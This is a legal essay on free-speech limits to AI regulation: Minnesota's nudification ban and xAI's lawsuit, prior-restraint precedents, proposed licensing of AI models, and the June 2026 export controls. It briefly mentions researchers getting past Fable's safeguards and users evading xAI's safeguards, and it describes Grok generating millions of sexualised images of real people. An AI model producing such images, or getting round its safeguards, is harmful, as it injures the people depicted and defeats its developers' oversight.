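Congress took a stricter approach in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act bans the sale of tools that are designed mainly to break the digital locks on films, music and other works, that have little other commercial use, or that companies market for this purpose. The ban applies whatever the buyer's reasons. Every three years, officials can let people break locks for certain lawful purposes, such as using film clips in teaching, but they cannot let anyone sell the tools. A teacher may therefore be allowed to break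 a lock but have no lawful supplier of the tool, much like a person who has the *Stanley* right to keep obscene films at home and no lawful way to buy them.

### The images behind Minnesota's law

In February 2026, three Minnesota women told legislators about a man who had used AI to make fake pornography of them and dozens of other women. One had known him for over 20 years. He had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). CNBC had reported in 2025 that he did not appear to have distributed the images and so had apparently committed no crime. However, one of the women told legislators that images of her were online.

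By then a much larger scandal had broken out over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, and people used it to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

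The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The figure is good evidence that Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale, but it includes images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes. The group did not study the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images altered a photograph of a real person without consent.

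Minnesota legislators passed the nudification law, HF 1606, by 197 votes to 1. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person. The law uses the state sexual assault statute's definition of "intimate part", which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

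Under the law that Davis and Pampuch describe in *Act Summary* (2026), anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program may not let users nudify images with it or nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to an account for crime victims. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. A user who asks for a fake nude and keeps it does not break this law.

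The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. Someone who paints a fake nude by hand in Photoshop is probably using an exempt tool. The exemption is less clear for someone who installs an image model on a laptop and types a request, because the user must apply skill to shaping the picture, not just to installing the model.

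### Is a ban on a feature a ban on speech?

xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, sued on July 27, 2026. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and must therefore pass strict scrutiny. The state replies that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature, and cites *Corley* and *Defense Distributed*, the cases on DVD-unlocking code and files for printing guns. If a court treated the law as neutral about content, it would apply intermediate scrutiny.

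This is one of the state's weaker arguments. The program in *Corley* unlocked a disc regardless of which film was on it. Grok uses much the same ability to add a hat to a photograph as to add a bare chest, and a court has to look at what the picture shows to tell whether xAI broke the law. The state points out that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated a rule as neutral even though officials had to look at the speech to apply it, but those rules did not ban depicting a particular thing.

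Minnesota could still win under strict scrutiny. The state's Supreme Court applied that test in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. The attorney general cites the case as showing that such images have no constitutional protection, which goes further than the ruling. *Casillas* may also hurt the state's case, because the law it upheld had limits that HF 1606 lacks. The earlier law applied only to people who shared images knowingly and without consent, and it had exemptions for matters such as medical treatment and the public interest.

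The state also argues that xAI has no standing, meaning no right to bring this claim. It says that offering an image tool is not speech, so only the users' speech is at stake, and that xAI cannot represent users whose conduct it forbids. xAI already bans nudifying real people and has sued a user for allegedly evading its safeguards. This is a good reason to doubt that xAI represents people who make fake nudes of their colleagues, but a weaker one when a user wants a picture of himself at the beach, which xAI has a commercial interest in supplying. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, the judge let a chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

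### Swimsuits, satire and consent

xAI argues that the law is overbroad because it covers harmless pictures. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one of its examples, an AI picture that turns J.D. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who used to govern New Jersey, into sumo wrestlers. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, adds that a service could break the law by letting a woman generate a picture of herself in a bikini.

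The state answers that satire is exempt because no reasonable person would take it as fact. But the law's test concerns the body part, not the scene. Nobody would believe the two governors wrestled each other, yet a viewer might well think Pritzker's chest looks like that. A Minnesota court could still read the law more narrowly, for example by deciding that a man's chest is not a "breast". The attorney general suggested asking the state's Supreme Court what the term covers.

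On swimwear, the state answers that the harm is in showing a part of someone's body that they had not chosen to show in that picture. A man photographed in a suit hasn't made that choice, unlike a swimmer who poses in trunks. This is a sensible account of the injury, but it doesn't explain why the law should apply when the person in the picture makes the request.

On consent, the attorney general argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The argument relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered a teacher who wanted to break a DVD's lock to show part of the film to her class. The judges thought she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button instead. But the teacher would still be showing the same film, whereas a photograph can't show something that hasn't happened, such as how a woman might look after breast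 reconstruction.

xAI is challenging the law as a whole, so the outcome depends partly on how much of what it bans is protected speech. The state complains that xAI gave examples but no numbers, while disclosing that it had made over 70,000 reports to NCMEC and suspended over 50,000 accounts in 2026. Those figures show serious misuse. They do not show what share of the pictures covered by HF 1606 would be lawful without it.

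The state has some evidence on this from RAINN, which runs a sexual assault hotline. RAINN told legislators that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were sexually explicit images of women made without consent. But researchers can count only the images they find, so such figures probably miss pictures that people make of themselves and keep.

The two sides also disagree about when the harm happens. xAI says the state has a different and presumably weaker interest in stopping people from making an image than in stopping them from distributing it. The attorney general replies that the injury occurs as soon as Grok makes the picture, and that Grok distributes it to the user anyway. If courts accept that making the picture causes the injury, that reasoning would also support a criminal law against people who make fake nudes and never show them to anyone.

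### The $50 billion objection

xAI calls the law a strict-liability rule, under which a company is responsible even if it did not know or intend what happened. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, summarises the company's reading: liability depends only on whether a user managed to create a covered image. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, as TechSpot reports. The arithmetic is right, but $500,000 is the maximum for each violation and a court could order far less.

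An obscenity case supports xAI's objection. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for having obscene books in their shops, even if they did not know what the books contained. The justices reasoned that a bookseller would then stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. An image company facing $500,000 penalties has a similar reason to refuse anything close to what the law prohibits.

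The comparison has limits, since the ordinance was criminal and HF 1606 is civil. The bookseller also sold works that other people had written, while Grok produces the image itself and software can check each one before the user sees it. Those checks make mistakes, though, and the law has no defence for a company that took reasonable care. A court could perhaps create one by deciding that a company does not "allow" what it has seriously tried to prevent. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable.

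HF 1606 leaves intact Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers pictures that a company's own model generates.

### Rulings on everything but the Constitution

No court has decided whether HF 1606 is constitutional. On July 31, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, which took effect the next day. In *Order*, Frank (2026) noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that any harm was not immediate.

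The federal Justice Department then filed a statement without taking a side on whether to block the law. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On September 4 Frank refused to grant a longer-lasting injunction. He again cited the delay, and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not repair). He thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

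xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is a hopeful sign for xAI, but it doesn't reveal which of the company's arguments they found persuasive. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold. xAI had originally asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI, so other companies should not assume that they are safe.

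### How Britain and the EU define a banned tool

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalizes making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years. The provider's intent and the safeguards it put in place both matter under the EU's ban on nudification systems.

| Law | What makes the tool illegal | How a general-purpose provider can comply | Does it bind a private user? |
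|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | A user can nudify an image with it | Prevent every covered image | No |
| Britain's law on child abuse images | Someone made or adapted it for creating them | Avoid designing or adapting it for this purpose | Yes, possession is a crime |
| The EU's nudification ban | It is intended for nudification, or such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and safeguards are inadequate | Take reasonable safeguards | No, if the use is purely personal |

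The British rule is the safest for general-purpose models because a broad image generator that can produce abuse images is not necessarily "made or adapted" for that purpose. The rule targets people who train a model on such material or add components for making it. But a careless company that sells a general tool without safeguards might escape it, so Britain has to rely on other laws, such as the Online Safety Act, to cover that case. The act that contains the rule also lets ministers authorise developers and child protection groups to test whether models can produce abuse images, since an unauthorised tester who produced one might commit a crime.

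The EU's rule covers careless companies without punishing a careful one for a single failure. But a provider may not know which safeguards are reasonable until a regulator or court decides. Minnesota's rule is clearer about the required result, but it makes even a careful provider liable when its safeguards fail.

### What happens when a tool disappears

Nudification sites depend on other companies for hosting, payments and advertising, so authorities can put pressure on them without finding their users. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received about 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, his office said ten sites had gone offline or stopped serving California.

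The market for nudification sites survived the lawsuit and the loss of ten sites. In July 2025, the publication Indicator found 85 such sites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Many relied on services from Amazon, Google or Cloudflare. A German think tank found that by October 2026, ten leading sites alone had over 38 million visits in a month. The two counts cover different sites and use different methods, so we cannot tell from them whether the lawsuit reduced total use.

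Models that people download are harder to remove. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to imitate particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Making one takes about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person may download many files and never use most of them, and some variants produce harmless pictures.

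Most of the files were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 its card processor cut it off over explicit content, and the site banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media, a technology news site, later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. The cut-off quickly changed a large site's rules, and some people probably gave up looking for the models. But nobody could recall the files users had saved, and users replaced part of the collection with little effort.

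A large provider is easier to influence because it has more to lose. In January 2026, days after Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok on its network from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app would still do it. Neither Britain nor Minnesota had a ban on nudification tools in force at the time, so public pressure and existing law had achieved this partial restriction without one.

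In response to Minnesota's law, HF 1606, xAI also disabled nudification for users in the state and added location controls, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The company reported that it was moderating over 10 percent more of these users' image-editing requests. This is the best evidence that the law affected a major provider. But it comes from xAI, which wanted to show that the law was a burden, and nobody has reported how many of the extra refusals stopped abuse. Some users may also have switched to another site or used a VPN.

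### What a general-purpose tool has to give up

xAI told the court that it can turn off nudification without shutting down the rest of Grok. Users can still restore old photographs or generate a dinosaur for a child to colour in. The state relies on this admission to argue that the law is narrow, and it is a fair point. A general-purpose provider does not have to give up image editing as a whole.

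Blocking only the unlawful pictures is much harder. Software can often recognise a nude, but it can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it consented. HF 1606 bans the image even if she did, but a provider still has to judge whether the person is identifiable and whether the body looks real, and each mistake could cost up to $500,000. The cheap solution is to refuse any request that would show more of a real person's body, including a man's request for a picture of himself in swimming trunks.

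The private user therefore loses some lawful uses even though the law does not bind him. He cannot easily see how a tattoo would look on his thigh or make a crude joke about a shirtless senator. A couple cannot ask Grok for an erotic picture of themselves. These losses are small compared with what the women in Minnesota described, and a skilled user can still make the same pictures by hand. But the exemption for skill mainly helps artists and people who can pay them, and a determined abuser can also learn Photoshop.

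An exception for consent would restore most of these uses, but a checkbox wouldn't be enough, because a man making a fake nude of his colleague would falsely claim to have consent. The provider could compare the photograph with a live scan of the user's face. That would allow pictures of oneself and stop most fakes of other people, but the company would then have a record linking users' faces to their sexual images.

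## When is approval before release a prior restraint?

Minnesota's nudification law penalises a company after its tool has made an unlawful picture. To prevent an epidemic, a legislature may want to act earlier and forbid developers to release a powerful model without official approval. That requirement could be a prior restraint if models are speech, which American courts have not settled. The Supreme Court almost never lets the government stop a particular publication, but it allows some licensing schemes with strict safeguards. Congress could probably write an approval law that satisfies the Court's rule for licensing, though it would be very different from the way governments approve medicines.

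### Why courts would rather punish than prevent

English printers needed a licence until 1695, when Parliament let the licensing law lapse. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, and thought that anyone who published something unlawful should face the consequences. Many of the American founders shared his objection to prior restraint, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*.

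The law prefers punishing speech after publication to restraining it beforehand, even though prison is worse than a delay. A prosecutor has to persuade a jury, which can read the text and hear what happened after it came out. A censor can block the text with a signature and has to guess at its effects. Prosecutors also charge few speakers, whereas a licensing rule makes everyone wait, including people whose work is harmless. Officials whose job is to look for dangerous material also tend to judge material dangerous. Finally, someone who disobeys a court order usually can't argue in defence that the order was unconstitutional, while someone who breaks a statute can challenge the statute that way.

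The difference is smaller in practice, because fear of a ruinous fine may keep a developer from releasing a model just as the refusal of a licence would.

### How much danger is enough?

In 1927 the *Saturday Press*, Jay Near's crudely antisemitic Minneapolis newspaper, accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. According to MTSU's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*, the police chief stopped vendors from selling it, saying it was "inciting to riot". The county attorney then asked a court to shut it down under a state law that let judges treat a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, like a noisy factory.

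In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court ruled for Near by five votes to four. Officials he had libelled could sue him, but the state couldn't make him satisfy a judge before he printed another issue. According to the official summary of the decision, the law was unconstitutional even though it aimed to prevent assaults and crime and allowed a defence for publishers who printed the truth with good motives.

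Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, the government could stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops" (quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*). He also accepted restraints on obscenity and on incitement to violence, but not restraints based only on a general fear of disorder.

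The US Supreme Court applied this to national security in 1971, after the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The government obtained court orders that stopped publication for about two weeks, until the justices lifted them by six votes to three. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

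All nine justices also wrote separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought courts could not stop the newspapers at all. William Brennan would have allowed an order only in wartime, if publication would inevitably, directly and immediately endanger troops or something equally vital, as FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study* explains. In the US Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". He believed the government was right about the risks of some documents, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would meet that test.

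Lawyers now often treat Stewart's words as the Court's test, though only Byron White joined his opinion. White voted for the newspapers even though he expected publication to do real damage. But he suggested that the answer might be different if Congress had passed a carefully limited law authorising such orders.

Eight years later, a case arose that did involve such a law. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, and lets the government ask a court to stop its disclosure.

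In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a government's resources, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and Congress had passed no law to stop their publication.

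The order lasted about six months. A newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

A government that wanted to stop the release of a model that could help design a virus would try to rely on *Progressive*. In *Governing AI R&D* (September 2025), Mark and Scher doubt that this would work. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones, and noted that AI had not yet shown destructive power the way the bomb had. The evidence has grown since. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, reports that the Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026. But a model's ability to do harm doesn't show that its release will "surely" cause any,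 because somebody still has to misuse it and get past any defences.

### What a licensing law needs

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's film censors. The state prosecuted him even though it admitted that the film was harmless.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction. It allowed film censorship to continue, because a state may stop obscene films, but it required three safeguards. The censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it within a short period fixed by law. The court must then decide promptly. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected.

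Maryland had none of these. A cinema owner who disagreed with the censors had to bring the case himself, with no assurance of a quick ruling, and in the only reported example the first court review had taken four months. Brennan, who wrote the opinion, worried that an owner would not think a single film worth a lawsuit. As a better example, he pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books that gave the seller a trial within a day and a decision within two days of the trial's end.

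The Court has since relaxed these requirements for licences that don't depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the rules applied equally to political rallies and picnics. The city still needed standards definite enough for a court to review a refusal.

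### Advice that is hard to refuse

A government can also stop a publication without refusing permission. A Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people's morals had no power to ban anything, but it sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for readers under 18, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and told them the police had the list. One distributor stopped selling the books, and a police officer visited to check what he had done with them.

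In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court called this a system of informal censorship and held it unconstitutional. People do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution, so the distributor's compliance was not really voluntary. Adults lost access to the books too, and no judge had found any of them obscene.

The Court unanimously applied the same idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce a company into punishing someone's speech. The justices assumed the allegations were true because they were deciding only whether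 the lawsuit could continue. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

An agency could put similar pressure on an AI developer. If the official who asks a company to delay a model also decides whether the company gets government contracts, the company may agree without receiving an order it could challenge. Testing before release can be genuinely voluntary, and officials are free to explain their worries. Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, a court would ask whether the company could safely have refused. But a court can only ask this if somebody sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to.

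### A licence to publish encryption

The closest precedent for licensing AI is the licensing of encryption software in the 1990s, when American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, because posting the code online counted as exporting it.

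In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, but the president had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority treated Bernstein's source code as expression, for much the same reason that the court in *Junger* gave a year later, but did not extend this to all software.

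Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. The withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent. Mark and Scher discuss *Bernstein* mainly as a case about whether code is speech. They do not mention that the appeals judges had rejected the licensing scheme for lacking *Freedman*'s safeguards, which makes the case law look more favorable to licensing than it is. Still, Congress could have corrected every fault that the judges found.

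### Would a licence for AI models pass?

Suppose Congress required federal approval before any developer could release a highly capable model, and an agency could refuse any model that gave substantial help with making viruses more dangerous. Mark and Scher, who want the government to restrict dangerous models, conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) that courts would probably uphold such a law. They expect courts to treat it as a licensing scheme, and they would add Freedman's safeguards and clear standards for refusal. On its page for the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, calls the analysis a starting point rather than the final word.

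A clear standard would name the dangerous ability and specify how to measure it, for example by how much the model improves a beginner's results on laboratory tasks. Terms like "unsafe" or "contrary to national security" would repeat the mistake in *Bernstein* by leaving too much to officials' discretion. Mark and Scher suggest starting from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, though they call these policies incomplete. They also want an agency that can adapt quickly, but a precise list will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and a catch-all clause would restore the discretion that courts object to.

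A short deadline is harder to meet because testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, while a film board can watch a film in an evening. Mark and Scher take the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models for an AI agency, but the Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new medicine in about ten months. A judge who expected a film board to act within days would not readily accept a review that long.

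The agency's deadline could depend on how the developer releases the model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the agency could approve it quickly and still ask for restrictions later. Nobody can recall open weights, so a longer review before their release is easier to justify. In either case, the deadline would have little effect unless the law let the release go ahead when the agency missed it.

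Congress can easily promise prompt court review, but a judge can't assess a model by watching it for two hours, as she could a film. Each side would bring experts, and some of the evidence might be secret, as it was in *Progressive*. A judge who didn't understand the tests might trust the agency, which would leave the developer with little protection beyond the agency's judgment.

The most serious problem with Mark and Scher's proposal is the burden of proof. One of their safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal, but they also describe a system in which companies must demonstrate safety before selling their products, as medicine makers do. When the evidence is inconclusive, a medicine stays off the market, but under *Freedman* a film gets shown. This difference is important for AI models because the evidence about much of what matters is inconclusive.

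One solution would be to make developers hand over their test results before the agency's deadline starts to run, and then require the agency to approve the model or prove to a court that it is dangerous. Brennan's reason for putting the burden on the censor is weaker here, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will sue if it has to, though a university group that wants to publish its model's weights may not sue.

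Even perfect procedures would not settle what the agency may refuse to approve. Maryland's censors could block an obscene film because obscenity is unprotected, but an explanation of how viruses spread does not fall into any unprotected category. Mark and Scher think the law would pass intermediate scrutiny, but they accept that a court might well treat tests for dangerous biology as a restriction on content. The law would then have to survive strict scrutiny.

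They base this on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack. *Holder* supports the view that preventing terrorism can justify restricting speech before anyone knows of a specific plot. But the case concerned a criminal law rather than a licensing requirement, and that law covered help given directly to named groups. The Court emphasised that people could still speak independently about those groups. Releasing a model to everyone is more like publishing a textbook than helping a particular group.

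Mark and Scher's best precedent may be a 2015 decision by a federal judge in Texas, who refused to block a State Department rule requiring Defense Distributed to get approval before putting its gun files online. An appeals court left that decision in place without deciding the free speech question, and the government settled in 2018. The 2015 decision shows that a judge can accept a requirement of approval before publication for something dangerous, but it came at an early stage of the case.

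Their conclusion is therefore plausible for a law that covers a few measurable dangers and makes the agency go to court. It is much less convincing for another system they discuss, in which developers need permission even to train a model. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an official would have to base a refusal on a forecast.

### Anthropic's two proposals

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would not make developers wait for approval. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for catastrophic risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also publish the results and hire independent evaluators.

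Anthropic offers legislators a range of options for when an agency could block a model. The agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Other options are meant to prevent abuse. One would bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Another would require it to sue, though in an emergency it could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse if a court did not uphold it in time.

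This is close to what *Freedman* requires. But one remedy would bar a company from deploying more covered models until it corrected a violation. If models are speech, that looks a little like the order in *Near*, which stopped future issues of a newspaper because of past ones, though the company could end the ban by filing a missing report or fixing a safeguard.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

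| | Film censors under *Freedman* | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court? | The censor | The agency, under one option | The Commerce Department |
| What must the government show? | That the film is unprotected | One of four kinds of violation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Can it stop a release before a court rules? | Yes, briefly | Yes, in an emergency, under one option | It must ask the court first |

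The draft's imminence requirement is closer to Stewart's test than to *Freedman*, though a "risk" is easier to prove than damage that will "surely" happen. Anthropic had proposed a limit about as strict as the one that protects newspapers, before any court had decided whether models should have that protection. A model that gives many people slightly more ability to make a weapon might never meet the draft's requirement, because nobody could say when one of them would use it.

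Safety advocates objected to many other parts of the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would have to prove the danger, so the court would still hear about it, but the instruction does favour the developer. Deciding without deference is easier to defend. Judges normally decide for themselves in free speech cases, and an agency that could win just by asserting a danger would have the power that *Freedman* took from film censors.

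The evaluators would be the government's main source of information about a model, and critics doubted that they would be rigorous. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. Evaluators would need no licence, and Bullock expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but less thorough evaluators would find fewer risks to report.

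The draft would also override some state laws on advanced AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, complained that the draft created no federal system that could change with the technology, because the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

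Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law and welcomed further discussion of the risk threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft bill and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

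Hashim attributes the draft to a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Fear that officials will punish their enemies is a legitimate reason to require a court order, and *Vullo* shows that this fear has a basis. But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Officials who could not meet the draft's standard might use those powers instead, as they did with an export-control order in June 2026, and the company would lose the protection the draft was supposed to provide.

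Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI are permanent. *Freedman* could allow this if the law limits the takedown to a short, fixed period and then requires the government to prove its case. Anthropic's June framework included such a power as an option. Adding it to the draft would answer much of the criticism, at least for models that stay on a company's servers. For open-weight models, the government would have to act before release.

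## Did the US government license AI models in 2026?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department to let any foreigner use its two most powerful models. It couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks after the department imposed this requirement, OpenAI withheld a new model from the public at the administration's request. The White House maintained that companies need no permission to release a model, and an order President Trump had signed on June 2 disclaimed any licensing system.

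### What the June order ruled out

Trump's executive order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the order Trump signed was milder. It gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners got it, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered".

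The order's disclaimer, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a promise not to license models, because officials can't cite the order as authority to require a licence but can still use any other law that gives them that authority.

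### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, to the general public. It released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations doing defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable every minute, lost access just before 10 pm.

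According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to AI models unprecedented. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software on an American server from abroad was not an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to give it power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds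 that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered all foreigners, including Canadians.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

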